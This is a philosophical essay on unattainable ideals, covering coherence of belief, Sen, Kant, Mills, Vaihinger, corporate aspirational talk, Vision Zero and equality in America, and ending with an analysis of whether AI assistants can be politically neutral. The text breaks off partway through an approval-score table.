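In 2017 the philosophers Glauber De Bona and Julia Staffel proved that if an incoherent person moves straight towards the nearest coherent degrees of confidence, she becomes more accurate whatever turns out to be true. The nearest coherent pair here is 0.55 and 0.45. The table compares moving to that pair with two other changes she might make.

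| Confidence in rain, no rain | Sum | Inaccuracy if it rains | Inaccuracy if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7, 0.6 (original) | 1.3 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| 0.6, 0.5 | 1.1 | 0.41 | 0.61 |
| 0.55, 0.45 | 1.0 | 0.405 | 0.605 |
| 0.4, 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.72 | 0.32 |

If she moves to 0.6 and 0.5, she is still incoherent, but she is more accurate whether or not it rains, so she can tell that this is an improvement without knowing anything about the weather. If she moves to 0.4 and 0.6, she becomes perfectly coherent but is much less accurate if it rains. So a short step towards the ideal in the right direction is a guaranteed improvement, but reaching the ideal isn't always one.

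Incoherence can also cost money. If she pays 70p for a ticket worth £1 if it rains and 60p for a ticket worth £1 if it doesn't, she has paid £1.30 for tickets that are certain to bring her £1. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. If her degrees of confidence move to 0.6 and 0.5, her certain loss falls from 30p to 10p. *Degrees of incoherence, Dutch bookability & guidance value* (2022) argues that this loss is a poor measure of how well someone's degrees of confidence guide her actions in general. It instead uses two scores like the squared errors above, one for accuracy and one for practical value. If the two scores are similar enough, some step towards coherence is certain to improve both.

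These results cover only particular changes that one person could make to her own confidence levels. They don't show that the more coherent of two people is always better informed. Someone who is 0.2 confident of rain and 0.75 confident of no rain is nearly coherent, but if it rains, his inaccuracy is about 1.20, far worse than the less coherent person's 0.45. She does have more inaccuracy she could avoid, since moving to the nearest coherent pair would reduce hers by 0.045 whatever the weather, and his by only about 0.001. It isn't obvious that this makes him the better thinker.

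*Approximate Coherentism and Luck* (2021) raises the further problem that an incoherent person who follows the standard advice to revise her confidence by Bayes' rule may become more or less coherent, depending on what she happens to learn. The rule multiplies her confidence in each hypothesis by how probable that hypothesis made the evidence, then divides by how probable the evidence was overall.

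Suppose the person who started at 0.7 and 0.6, a total of 1.3, looks at her barometer. She thinks it has a 70 per cent chance of falling if rain is coming, a 20 per cent chance if it isn't, and a 50 per cent chance overall. If it falls, her new degrees of confidence in rain and in no rain are 0.7 × 0.7 ÷ 0.5 = 0.98 and 0.6 × 0.2 ÷ 0.5 = 0.24, which add up to 1.22. If it doesn't fall, they are 0.42 and 0.96, which add up to 1.38. She reasons the same way in both cases, but she comes closer to coherence if the barometer falls and moves further from it if it doesn't. It would be odd to call her more rational because the barometer fell.

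### Do we need the ideal at all?

If resemblance to an ideal is an unreliable guide, it may be better to compare the available options directly. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen argues for this in *The Idea of Justice* (2009). He criticises political philosophers, above all John Rawls, for starting by asking what a perfectly just society would be like. Sen thinks that an answer is neither necessary nor sufficient for deciding which of two real societies is more just.

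Knowing what the ideal is isn't sufficient for deciding which alternative is better, because we would still need to know how to rank departures from it. Sen points out that someone who prefers red wine to white may prefer either to a mixture of the two, although the mixture resembles red wine more than white wine does.

We don't need to know the ideal to judge which of two things is better, because we often compare things without thinking about the best possible one. Sen's example is that we don't need to know that Everest is the highest mountain to find out which of two other mountains is higher. Likewise, we don't need a theory of the perfect court to see that a court whose judges take bribes is less just than one that has honest judges but is otherwise the same.

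Sen also notes that people who disagree about how to weigh different values may still agree on some comparisons. The scholar and the train passenger disagree about translations A and B. But if a third translation scored (0.50, 0.30), both would rank it last, because it is worse than A and B in both respects. A publisher could reject it without settling their dispute or describing the perfect translation.

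The American philosopher A. John Simmons replied in 2010 that the higher of two peaks is not always the right one to climb, because it may not be on the way to the highest. People who want a just society may have to pass up a quick improvement that would make later ones harder. A city might reduce traffic sooner by widening its roads than by building a railway, but it may then have no land left for the tracks. This is a good reason to look beyond the next step, but a weaker defence of ideals that nobody can reach. The city only has to compare the two plans over fifty years, and neither has to lead to a perfect transport system.

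A different reply to Sen is that an ideal may supply the terms of comparison. We can compare two mountains because we already know that height is what matters and how to measure it. With justice, people disagree about what to measure, and working out what a perfectly just society would be like is one way to find out. Someone who imagines the perfect court may realise that it would provide an interpreter for every defendant who needed one, and then notice that her local court does not.

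Whether we need an ideal to compare two things seems to depend on the quality we are comparing. Length has no maximum, and nobody needs the idea of an infinitely long rope to compare two ropes. But a drawing is less round exactly to the extent that it departs from a circle, so someone who had no idea what a perfect circle was would not understand the comparison. Impartiality seems to be like roundness, since we identify partiality by what a judge does that an impartial judge would not.

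But we may know from an ideal which features to compare and still not know how to weigh them. Suppose one court has excellent interpreters but a judge who is slightly prejudiced against tenants, while another has a completely fair judge but interpreters who often make mistakes. The perfect court would have neither fault, so we can't learn which of these two is closer to it by describing it more fully. To decide, we would have to find out how many tenants lose cases they should have won, how many defendants are convicted because of a mistranslation, and how bad each of those results is.

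## What separates a guiding ideal from a comforting fiction?

Kant thought that an idea of reason is never faulty in itself, and that only people's use of it can go wrong. If he is right, the same ideal can guide one person and merely comfort another. For example, someone who can't tell which of two courts is closer to impartiality may still be trying to make both fairer, while other people profess impartiality and never look at a verdict.

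### Lazy and perverted reason

Kant describes two ways of misusing the idea of a supreme intelligence. He calls the first lazy reason (A689/B717), after an ancient argument that Cicero reports. According to this argument, if you are fated to recover from an illness, you will recover whether or not you call a doctor, so calling one is pointless. The Stoic philosopher Chrysippus answered that you may be fated to recover because you call the doctor.

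Kant uses the name "lazy reason" for any principle that leads people to treat an investigation as complete when they have only stopped investigating. For example, people who explain a mountain range by the decrees of a wise creator have no reason to ask what pushed the rock upwards.

Kant's remedy is to apply the idea of purpose more widely. If only some things in nature had a purpose, people could cite the purpose of mountains and look no further for an explanation. But if we regard everything in nature as purposeful, calling mountains purposeful explains nothing about them in particular, and we still have to find out how they formed.

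In the error Kant calls perverted reason (A692/B720), people reverse the proper order of inquiry. They start with a designer, imagine it as humanlike, and read its supposed purposes into nature before studying physical causes. For example, a popular eighteenth-century French book claimed that the sea has tides so that ships can enter harbours more easily, but the Mediterranean has almost no tides and had some of the busiest harbours in the world. Kant adds that such people argue in a circle, since they assume the purposes that were supposed to prove that a designer exists.

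People can misuse moral ideals in the same two ways. Suppose a company professes equal pay for equal work. A manager guilty of lazy reason says that the company already pays equally, so nobody needs to compare salaries. Suppose someone compares them anyway and finds that women earn 8 per cent less than men in the same job. A manager guilty of perverted reason assumes that the company pays people what their work is worth and concludes that the women must be less productive.

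Kant lets us think ourselves closer to unity only as far as experience verifies it, and this rule excludes both mistakes. If the company checks 6 of its 20 departments, and finds and corrects unfair gaps in 2, it may believe that it has come closer to equal pay in those 2. It has learned nothing about the 14 it didn't check. And where an ideal is out of reach, people are never entitled to declare the work finished, however much progress they verify.

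People can easily evade the rule if they decide what counts as verification after seeing the results. The manager, for example, could keep changing which jobs count as "the same" until the gap disappeared.

### How could something unknown oblige anyone?

Friedrich Nietzsche's *Twilight of the Idols* (1889) includes a one-page history of the "true world", the higher reality that philosophers and priests have contrasted with the world we live in. In his telling, wise people first claimed to live in the true world already. Christianity then promised it to repentant sinners. In the third stage, which he attributes to Kant, nobody can reach it, prove it or promise it to anyone, but the thought of it is still "a consolation, an obligation, an imperative".

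In the fourth stage, people notice that if nobody has attained the true world, nobody knows it either. Nietzsche asks, "how could something unknown obligate us?" In the fifth stage, people find the idea useless, conclude that it is refuted, and abolish it.

The step from "unattained" to "unknown" is the weakest. No one has drawn a perfect circle, but we know exactly what one is. No one has lived in a world at perpetual peace, but Kant could still define it. If "unknown" means only that we don't know whether something exists, this is no objection to a regulative ideal, because people who use one don't claim that its object exists.

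The objection is stronger when people can't say what their ideal is. Kant can answer it for the idea of a supreme intelligence, because he thinks the obligation comes from our own interest in connecting what we know. This defence isn't available to a government that demands sacrifices for a future society nobody can describe. Citizens can't tell whether a sacrifice brings that society closer, and the government has given them no other reason to make it.

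Nietzsche also infers from an idea's uselessness that it is refuted. That doesn't follow for claims about the world, since the claim that Caesar had an odd number of hairs may be true but useless. But people adopt a regulative principle for what it helps them do, not as a truth, so if it is useless, they have a good reason to drop it.

He also suspects that people invent a better world to take revenge on this one, and sometimes they probably do. But a bitter tenant can be right that the roof leaks, so we can't dismiss a standard just because we dislike the motives of the people who apply it.

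### Mills on what ideals leave out

The philosopher Charles Mills thought that an ideal can do harm even when its content is clear. In *“Ideal Theory” as Ideology* (2005), he criticised political philosophers for working out principles of justice for an imaginary society and paying little attention to real ones. In the imaginary society, families treat their members well, institutions work as they should and nobody has a history of oppression. This approach treats slavery, colonialism and segregation as deviations to deal with later. John Rawls, for example, wrote his theory of justice in the United States during the civil rights movement and hardly mentioned race.

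Mills calls this way of working an ideology, meaning a set of ideas that serves one group's interests by distorting how people see society. Most philosophers were white men from comfortable backgrounds, and he thinks it was easy for them, without any plot, to leave out injustices they had never suffered.

This can happen with mortgages. In a society that had never discriminated, it might be fair for banks to lend according to each family's wealth. But in the 1930s an American federal agency drew maps that marked Black neighbourhoods as bad risks. Many families there could not get mortgages, so they had no house to leave to their children. If banks now lend to the grandchildren according to family wealth, they carry the old discrimination forward, but someone who has thought only about the ideal society would see nothing wrong.

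In *Uncommon Features* (2022), the philosopher Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò defends ideal theory against part of this criticism. Following Leif Hancox-Li, he argues that theories, ideal or not, do not themselves make claims about the actual world, so it is a category mistake to accuse ideal theory of misdescribing society.

This reply is consistent with Kant's view that the fault lies in how people use an idea, but it doesn't remove Mills's worry. A map can leave out a city's slums without implying that there are none. But if officials plan the water supply with no other map, the slums will go without water, and the officials will still need a better map even though they are to blame.

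*Ideal Theory in Social Ontology as Ideology* accepts that ideal theory may work as an ideology, including in social ontology, the study of what groups and institutions are. It places ideal and nonideal theory on a continuum, with no sharp line between them, and argues that philosophers should move away from the strongly ideal end. This suggests checking what a particular theory omits and whether the omission matters for the decision at hand. Ignoring friction does little harm when we calculate how a puck slides across smooth ice, but we can't ignore it when designing brakes, because they use friction to stop.

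### Useful untruths

A comforting fiction isn't bad simply because it is untrue. In *The Philosophy of "As If"* (1911), the German philosopher Hans Vaihinger defended assumptions that people know to be false. According to the encyclopedia entry *Vaihinger, Hans (1852–1933)*, he distinguished hypotheses, which people hope to verify, from fictions, which they know to be false. "Humans are descended from lower mammals" is a hypothesis, which we can try to verify by looking for fossils. The poet Goethe described all animals as variations on a single archetype, but he never thought that such an animal had lived, so the archetype is a fiction. We should choose between competing hypotheses by how probable they are, and between competing fictions by how useful they are.

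The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hans Vaihinger* explains that Vaihinger counted both simple departures from reality and outright contradictions as fictions. Physicists who calculate the Earth's orbit may treat the Earth as a single point, which is false but harmless, because its width of about 12,700 km is tiny compared with the 150 million km to the Sun. Treating a circle as a polygon is contradictory, since a circle has no straight sides, but it can help someone calculate the circle's area. If the radius is 1, the circle's area is about 3.142. A regular six-sided polygon inside it has an area of about 2.60, and one with 96 sides has an area of about 3.139.

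Critics object that anything follows from a contradiction, so a contradictory assumption could not guide anyone. The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah answers on Vaihinger's behalf that part of the skill of using a model is knowing which inferences to draw. Someone who treats a circle as a polygon to calculate its area knows not to look for corners on the circle.

Vaihinger denied that a useful assumption must be true, but he also required every fiction to be justified by what it accomplishes for science. In *As If* (2017), Appiah develops this view and calls idealisations "useful untruths". According to a review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he suggests asking of any idealisation which falsehoods people are treating as true, why doing so might be useful, and for what purposes.

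In Prospect's *Our thinking is grounded in false assumptions*, Appiah gives the example of the ideal gas, which physicists imagined as a collection of tiny, perfectly elastic spheres. In the usual version, the molecules take up no room and do not attract one another. These assumptions cause little error when the molecules are far apart. For 44 grams of carbon dioxide at 27 °C in a 24.6-litre container, the theory predicts a pressure of 1 atmosphere, correct to within about half a per cent. If we squeeze the same gas into half a litre, the theory predicts 49 atmospheres, but the real pressure is about 38. Engineers can find out where the false assumptions stop being useful, and they use a more complicated formula from there on.

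Suppose an employer says that everyone at the company is family. This is false, because the company can make employees redundant. But it may be useful to the employer, because employees who believe it may not ask for a pay rise. Comfort is a use too, so we need to ask what an untruth is useful for and to whom, not just whether it is useful.

Vaihinger noticed that people tend to forget which of their assumptions are fictions, and called this the law of ideational shifts. Kant had a similar worry, that people will turn a regulative principle into a constitutive one. Before the 2008 financial crisis, for example, many analysts who valued American mortgages assumed that house prices would not fall across the whole country at once. The assumption made their calculations easier, and nothing since the 1930s had contradicted it. Banks came to rely on it as a fact, and lost enormous sums when it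 turned out to be false.

A guiding ideal also doesn't have to be something we know to be false. The review of Appiah's book points out that Vaihinger's favourite example, Kant's instruction to act as if we were free, doesn't fit Vaihinger's own theory, because Kant thought we don't know whether we are free. The reviewer suggests a wider notion that covers any case where people act as if something were true without believing it. People can also take comfort in a truth. No hospital can prevent every infection, for example, and a surgeon could use that fact as an excuse for not washing his hands.

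Appiah is wary of guiding conduct by perfect models. He thinks that people, who can't calculate perfectly, would do better with simple rules of thumb than by trying to be perfectly rational. Like Sen, he criticises philosophers who use an image of utopia as a guide, and he argues that people learned to value equality by noticing what was wrong with particular kinds of unequal treatment.

The reviewer replies that a standard can be correct even if people do worse by trying to follow it. A doctor in an emergency may save more patients with a checklist than by estimating the probability of every possible disease. Perfect reasoning from the evidence may still be the standard for judging which diagnosis was best supported. This seems right, and it means that an ideal can guide people who don't have it in mind. It may guide the doctor indirectly, provided that somebody uses it to improve the checklist.

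### What happens when companies profess ideals

Management researchers have studied whether professed ideals change what organisations do. Many of them work on corporate social responsibility (CSR), meaning companies' efforts to treat workers, the public and the environment well. In *CSR as Aspirational Talk*, Christensen, Morsing and Thyssen (2013) argue that a gap between a company's words and actions isn't necessarily bad, because announcing an ideal is itself an act that can stimulate improvements even if the company doesn't fully live up to it. Penttilä, in *Aspirational Talk in Strategy Texts*, counts ideals that an organisation cannot yet live up to among such aspirations.

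Lisa Koep examined this idea in her doctoral thesis, *Probing Aspirational Talk in CSR Communication* (2018). According to a summary by Emerald Publishing, she interviewed CSR professionals in Britain, Ireland and the United States and found that public statements prompt action inside a company and make it accountable to outsiders. One executive called such statements a "commitment device". These interviews show how a promise might work, but people whose job is to promote responsibility have a reason to think their announcements matter. We also can't learn from interviews what the companies would have done if they had said nothing.

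Other researchers study decoupling, which happens when an organisation adopts a policy and carries on as before. The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued in 1977 that organisations often adopt the policies society expects of them and then shield their everyday work from those policies. In 2001 James Westphal and Edward Zajac tested a version of this on large American companies that had announced plans to buy back their own shares, which investors usually welcome. Many of the companies did not carry out their plans, especially those whose chief executives had a lot of power over the board.

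The chemical industry offers a case closer to an unreachable ideal. After a gas leak at Bhopal in India killed thousands of people in 1984, American chemical companies joined a programme called Responsible Care, in which they promised to keep improving their environmental performance. In a 2000 study, Andrew King and Michael Lenox compared members with non-members. They found no evidence that the programme had made its members improve faster, and members were improving more slowly than non-members. At the time, the programme did not penalise companies that broke their promises.

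The largest body of evidence concerns governments. In 2005 Emilie Hafner-Burton and Kiyoteru Tsutsui published an analysis of political repression around the world between 1976 and 1999. Governments that ratified human rights treaties often did not improve, and some became more repressive. But where citizens had more links to international human rights organisations, governments tended to treat people better. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui concluded that governments often sign treaties for show, and that activists can then use the treaties' principles against the governments that signed them.

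Such effects are difficult to measure because observers' standards change too. Christopher Fariss argued in 2014 that monitors had become stricter over the years and were counting more acts as abuses. A government that behaved the same in 1980 and 2000 would look worse in 2000. Once he allowed for this, governments that had ratified the convention against torture had better records than those that had not. So treaties may be less empty than the earlier study suggests, although governments that already intended to behave well may have been more willing to sign.

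*Vicious and Virtuous Circles of Aspirational Talk* (2020) proposes an explanation of why talk only sometimes leads to action. When managers use lofty language to persuade themselves, employees start to compare the words with what the company does. If the managers just keep repeating the message, tensions build up and employees stop caring. The article's proposed remedy is "agonistic rhetoric", which leaves room for people to contest the company's claims. The explanation is theoretical, but it agrees with the findings on treaties and on powerful chief executives. In all three cases, a promise seems more likely to change conduct if someone else can hold the promiser to it.

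However, critics can be too quick to allege hypocrisy. In *Timely hypocrisy* (2019), Christensen, Morsing and Thyssen observe that people may now take almost any kind of company statement, even a graph, as a sign of it. If every shortfall brings that charge, a company is safest promising nothing, which leaves its critics no promise to hold it to.

### Five tests and two cases

These arguments and findings suggest five tests for whether an ideal guides the people who profess it. Two cases show how the tests work.

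Vision Zero is the easier case. In 1997 the Swedish parliament adopted the long-term goal that nobody should be killed or seriously injured in road traffic. A city can sometimes go a year without a road death, as Helsinki did up to July 2025, but a country with millions of drivers probably can't.

The harder case is the statement in the American Declaration of Independence (1776) that all men are created equal. In 1857 Abraham Lincoln described equality as a standard for a free society, "even though never perfectly attained, constantly approximated". He was describing a regulative ideal, though he didn't use the term. But for many of the signers, who held other people in slavery, the statement looks like a comforting fiction.

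A guiding ideal ranks the options people actually have. This test comes from Kant, who used the wise man to measure how far people fall short. Vision Zero passes easily. Replacing traffic lights with a roundabout may cause more minor collisions, but it prevents deaths because drivers must slow down and rarely hit each other head-on. Someone minimising accidents might keep the lights, whereas Vision Zero favours the roundabout. The ideal of equality also ranks some options clearly. In 1780 Pennsylvania passed a law that freed the future children of enslaved women, but only at age 28. This was better than leaving slavery untouched and worse than freeing everyone at once. The ideal helps less in choosing between two policies that make people equal in different respects, such as income and education.

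An ideal that guides people should also show them that something they do is wrong. No source states this as a test, but it can be inferred from Mills's argument, since an ideal that never gives its holders reason to criticise themselves leaves their advantages unchallenged. Swedish road engineers used to blame most crashes on drivers. Under Vision Zero they share the responsibility, so if a tired driver crosses the centre line and dies, the engineers have to ask why there was no barrier. They put wire barriers down the middle of many main roads, and deaths on those roads fell by about 80 per cent.

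Slavery was just as plainly incompatible with equality, but people found a way to avoid that conclusion. In the Dred Scott case of 1857, Chief Justice Roger Taney argued that the Declaration could not have included Black people, because the signers' conduct would then have contradicted their principles. This is perverted reason, because he interpreted the ideal to fit the signers' conduct instead of judging their conduct by it. In a speech five years earlier, Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery, had reasoned the other way, praising the Declaration's principles and calling the celebration of them in a slaveholding country a sham.

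Other people should be able to check whether the holders of an ideal are making progress. Kant's rule requires verification, but the idea that others should be able to do it is an inference from research on companies and treaties. Anyone can look up Sweden's road deaths, which fell by 59 per cent, from 541 in 1997 to 221 in 2019. Road deaths also fell by 51 per cent in Great Britain, which had no national policy like Vision Zero, so the figures show that Sweden's roads became safer but not how much Vision Zero contributed. Deaths are also hard to conceal, though officials might be tempted to classify some serious injuries as minor.

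In the American case, it mattered who had the power to check practice against the ideal. The Massachusetts constitution of 1780 declared that all men are born free and equal. The next year an enslaved woman, later known as Elizabeth Freeman, sued for her freedom on that basis and won, and further cases soon ended slavery in the state. Virginia's declaration of rights had similar words, but in 1806 the state's highest court refused to apply them to enslaved Black people. Massachusetts also had few enslaved people, compared with about two fifths of the population in Virginia, so white people there had much less to lose by taking the words seriously.

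When people fall short of an ideal that is guiding them, they change what they do. This test is an inference from Kant's account of lazy reason. Sweden aimed for no more than 270 road deaths in 2007, but 471 people died. The government then set a target of 220 for 2020 and began to publish yearly figures on causes it could influence, such as how many drivers kept to the speed limit. In 2020, when the pandemic reduced traffic, 204 people died. A later deadline alone might have been an excuse, but the government also changed how it worked. After declaring in 1776 that all men are created equal, the United States took 89 years and a civil war to abolish slavery, and the Southern states then spent decades finding new ways to keep Black citizens from voting. A historian applying this test in 1850 would have had good reason to call the ideal of equality a fiction, at least as most white Americans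 held it.

Finally, people should be able to say what would lead them to give the ideal up. Vaihinger supports this test when he requires that fictions be justified by what they accomplish. Kant does too, up to a point, since he makes the duty to pursue perpetual peace depend on nobody's having proved it impossible. People can keep an ideal after a failure, as long as they recognise some possible reason to give it up. Vision Zero does worst on this test. If the money for another barrier would save more lives in a hospital, that is a good reason to stop short of zero, but the policy's founders insisted that nobody may trade life and health for other benefits of road traffic. They had convenience and speed in mind, and their principle doesn't cover cases where lives are at stake on both sides.

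Some Americans did give up the ideal of equality for stated reasons. In 1861 Alexander Stephens, the vice-president of the Confederacy, said that the founders had been wrong to assume the races were equal, and that the new government rested on the opposite idea. His reasons were false and the result was monstrous, but he took the words of the Declaration more seriously than Taney, who kept the words but denied that they applied to Black people. By these tests, white supremacy also guided the Confederacy, since its supporters used it to rank laws and to condemn fellow citizens who broke them. The tests can show that an ideal is guiding people, but we need a separate moral argument to show that they should follow it.

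## Which kind of unattainable is neutrality in an AI assistant?

Fisher and colleagues give seven reasons why an AI assistant can't be completely neutral, and they support different conclusions. Some would make a neutral answer a contradiction, like a flat map with every distance true to scale. Another would show only that nobody could confirm that an assistant was neutral. Two concern how companies currently build assistants, so better training might fix those problems, though it couldn't make a contradictory ideal achievable. If the ideal is contradictory, developers may also be unable to tell which of two assistants is closer to it.

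### Procedure, aim and effect

Fisher and colleagues start from John Rawls, who wrote in *Political Liberalism* (1993) that neutrality may mean the state does nothing "intended to favor or promote any particular comprehensive doctrine rather than another". A comprehensive doctrine is a person's whole view of what is right and good in life, such as Catholicism.

Rawls calls this neutrality of aim and distinguishes it from neutrality of procedure and of effect. A procedure is neutral if people can justify it without appealing to moral values, or by appealing only to values like impartiality and consistency. A state is neutral in effect if it doesn't make people more likely to adopt one doctrine than another. Rawls admits that his own theory of justice is not neutral in procedure, because it rests on substantive moral principles, but he hopes that it is neutral in aim.

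Rawls gives up neutrality of effect as impracticable, because even a just constitution influences which ways of life gain followers. For example, a sect that keeps its members by isolating them will probably lose some if schools teach all children their legal rights. This obstacle is a fact about how societies work, not a contradiction. Dai and Xiao (2025), in *Embracing Contradiction*, report that Rawls thought nobody could achieve all three kinds of neutrality together, but his claim was narrower. He thought neutrality of effect was unattainable on its own.

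A company might write instructions that favour no party, but its assistant might still lean to one side because of the text it learned from. *Neutrality, Political* points out that the choice between neutral reasons or intentions and equal impact should reflect the values people use to justify neutrality. Fisher and colleagues want neutrality partly because biased models shift users' opinions. That concern is about effects, so it supports aiming for equal impact, the kind of neutrality Rawls abandoned. But Rawls was thinking of a constitution's influence over generations, and a company may have more control over how its assistant affects a user's opinions in ten minutes.

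### Positions, midpoints and tolerance

Fisher and colleagues argue that nobody can respond to a political topic without taking some position. But an assistant can take a position without favouring a side, so a neutral answer need not be a contradiction. If a user asks whether her country should leave a trade agreement, the assistant can set out the best arguments for leaving and for staying. It then takes the position that both sides deserve a hearing, but no position on whether the country should leave.

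Wording can be harder to keep neutral. In the abortion debate, one side says "unborn child" and the other says "foetus", and an answer has to use some term. An assistant can use both, but there may not always be a word that everyone accepts. The argument therefore shows that no answer can be neutral between all possible positions, including positions on whether to be neutral, but it leaves open whether an answer can be neutral between two particular ones.

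Another argument is that the middle of the political spectrum is also a position. This is correct, so an assistant that splits the difference on every tax question is centrist rather than neutral. *The Impossibility of Political Neutrality* (Iwasa, 2010), which Fisher and colleagues cite, makes a related point with numbers. Suppose one citizen wants the state to provide −4 units of something and another wants 6. The state can provide 1, which is 5 away from what each wants. If a third citizen wants exactly 1, the state favours him by providing it, and no number is equally far from all three.

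Iwasa adds that the state could approximate neutrality by providing 1,000 units, which nobody wants. The distances would then be 1,004, 994 and 999. The largest is only 1 per cent more than the smallest, so by ratio they are almost equal. But the gap between the largest and the smallest would grow from 5 to 10, so by that measure the state would move further from neutrality.

The arithmetic proves that equal distance from everyone is usually impossible, but it applies to someone who has to choose a single amount. A government must set one rate of income tax, while an assistant can describe three proposed rates without recommending any of them.

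Fisher and colleagues also argue that neutrality rests on values such as tolerance and civility, which some people reject. Iwasa quotes the legal scholar Michael Perry, who wrote that there is "no neutral justification for neutral political justification". A theocrat who thinks that false religions should have no public voice will not accept that an assistant should explain those religions fairly. So neutrality would contradict itself if it had to be neutral about its own value.

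An AI assistant can be neutral between political parties without being neutral about elections. A football referee isn't neutral about whether the players should follow the rules, but he can still be neutral between the teams. Fisher and colleagues similarly concede that political principles might have a neutral justification if people accept that this neutrality depends on values like tolerance. A theocrat who rejects elections can fairly complain that the assistant opposes his view of politics, but not that it therefore favours one of two parties that both accept them.

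### When silence takes a side

If an assistant refuses to discuss a referendum, the campaign with more money for advertising keeps its advantage. Fisher and colleagues conclude that nobody can be neutral by doing nothing, because inaction favours the stronger side.

Iwasa discusses an example from the philosopher Alan Montefiore in which two children each ask their father to support them in a quarrel. The older, stronger child will win whether the father stays out of it or helps both equally. Joseph Raz used this example to show that neutrality and fairness are different. For Raz, people are neutral in the main sense if they help or hinder both parties equally and act as they do because the effect is equal. The father may therefore be neutral and still treat the younger child unfairly. On this view, the argument about silence shows that neutrality can leave people with unequal chances, not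 that silence can't be neutral.

Neutrality also depends on what counts as hindering someone. Raz's example is Uruguay, which traded with neither side when Somalia and Ethiopia were at war. Suppose Uruguay could have sold both countries a useful commodity that only one of them lacked. If not selling it counts as hindering the country that lacked it, Uruguay favoured the other country by doing nothing. But if Uruguay had started supplying military goods to one side after the fighting began, most people would have said it had broken its neutrality.

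As Iwasa reads him, Raz thinks that there are always several baselines for judging whether someone has helped or hindered, and that we have no rational grounds for preferring one to another. Wojciech Sadurski, another legal philosopher, replied that the right baseline is what the parties could rationally expect. Iwasa answers that rational parties in the same situation may expect different things.

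A company can face the same problem. Suppose its assistant writes leaflets for two campaigns all year, and the company turns this service off for both campaigns a month before the vote. The company now treats them equally compared with a world without the assistant, but compared with the month before, it has done more harm to the campaign that can't afford a writer.

"Neutral" is therefore incomplete until someone chooses a baseline, just as "10 km away" is incomplete until someone says from where. Without a baseline, the ideal is unclear, which is Laudan's complaint about semantically utopian goals, but it isn't contradictory. A company can state its baseline, though its critics may think it should have chosen another.

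### What Raz's degrees can support

Fisher and colleagues defend pursuing neutrality by citing Raz's remark that people can "deviate from complete neutrality to a greater or lesser extent". Raz is a surprising source to cite, since his book *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) has a section on the impossibility of strict political neutrality, and *The Unorthodox Liberalism of Joseph Raz* (1991) describes him as rejecting neutrality as both impossible and undesirable. Iwasa even reads him as denying that a state can approximate it.

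These claims are compatible, because we can sometimes compare degrees of neutrality in one respect without being able to compare them overall. Suppose an assistant agrees to write 98 of every 100 leaflets that one party requests and 95 of every 100 that its rival requests. It is closer to neutral than one that agrees to 98 and 40. If a third assistant writes every leaflet for both parties but refuses to write speeches for one of them, however, we can't use the remark about degrees to rank it against the other two.

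Raz also distinguishes narrow neutrality, which covers only what the sides want because of their conflict, from comprehensive neutrality, which covers everything useful in it. A country that continues to sell food to one side in a war breaks only comprehensive neutrality, while a country that sells weapons to one side breaks both. An assistant could come close to narrow neutrality by writing campaign leaflets equally well for both political parties. To be comprehensively neutral, it would also have to help both equally with spreadsheets and travel plans, even if only one party's volunteers used it for these tasks.

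So Raz's remark supports the idea that we can approach neutrality in a particular respect, once people have agreed on the parties and the baseline. Fisher and colleagues need more than this to support their claim that very different techniques all bring us closer to true neutrality.

Dai and Xiao argue that developers should keep using measures of neutrality or fairness even when no system can satisfy them all. Their main example is fairness in prediction. Suppose a program flags released prisoners who it predicts will reoffend. Let *p* be the share of a group who do reoffend, PPV the share of flagged people who reoffend, and FNR the share of reoffenders whom the program fails to flag. The share of people who don't reoffend but are flagged anyway is then

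FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Suppose a program's positive predictive value is 80 per cent and its false negative rate is 30 per cent for each of two groups. If half of one group reoffends, the false positive rate for that group is 17.5 per cent. If a fifth of the other group reoffends, its false positive rate is 4.4 per cent. The program can't equalise all three measures unless the groups reoffend at the same rate or its predictions are perfect. But if the groups reoffended at rates of 21 and 20 per cent, their false positive rates would be 4.7 and 4.4 per cent, which may be close enough. Dai and Xiao also cite research on 18 real datasets in which many models came close to satisfying conflicting measures of fairness.

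A contradictory ideal can therefore still give direction if its requirements don't diverge too much. Some of neutrality's requirements do. Fisher and colleagues count both giving everyone the same answer and reflecting each user's own views as ways to approximate neutrality. An assistant can't do both when a socialist and a conservative ask the same question. A company that measured both would learn what it gives up with either policy, but not which policy to choose.

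### What nobody can check

Fisher and colleagues argue that the consequences of an action are uncertain and that nobody can fully discern a decision-maker's intentions. If so, we could never be sure that an assistant was neutral in effect or in aim. Neutrality could still be a coherent standard, and an assistant might already meet it without anyone being able to prove it.

We can also estimate an effect without knowing it exactly. Researchers could ask one group of voters to discuss a proposed tax with an assistant and another group to discuss gardening, then compare support for the tax. With 1,000 people in each group and about half supporting the tax, the margin of error for the difference would be roughly 4.4 percentage points. With about 19,000 in each group, it would be 1 point. No number of people would bring it to zero, and the result might not hold for another question or another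 country.

Intentions are harder to measure, but people can find evidence of them. Courts decide whether a defendant meant to kill someone, even though they have no access to the defendant's mind. Similarly, a company's internal messages and its instructions to its assistant may reveal whether it meant to favour a party.

### Biased data and random answers

The remaining two arguments are about technology. One is based on bias in the training text and the raters, and the other on the random choice of words. Fisher and colleagues themselves describe completely removing bias as an unsolved research problem, which is a weaker claim than calling it impossible.

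A biased source can still produce an unbiased result if we can correct for the bias. If a thermometer reads 2 degrees too high, we can subtract 2, but only if we have a reliable thermometer to compare it with. The deeper difficulty with biased data is that developers need a standard for what counts as an unbiased answer before they can correct it, and people may disagree about that standard.

Randomness is a smaller problem. Developers can remove nearly all the variation between answers to an identical question by making the model always choose the most probable next word. They don't need to if every answer the model might give is neutral. But when answers vary, a developer who checks only whether they are neutral on average can miss biased ones. If 1 in 1,000 answers is partisan, a million answers will include about 1,000 partisan ones, even if these are split evenly between the two sides.

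### Defining neutrality by approval

Fisher and colleagues also say that an answer that looks neutral from one political or cultural perspective may look biased from another. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses these differing judgments to define neutrality. It defines an answer to a controversial question about values as neutral if the answer gets as much approval as possible from people on opposing sides while keeping their approval balanced.

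The definition has two steps. Suppose three answers to a question about gun control get these average approval scores, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Answer | Supporters of stricter laws | Opponents |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.68 |
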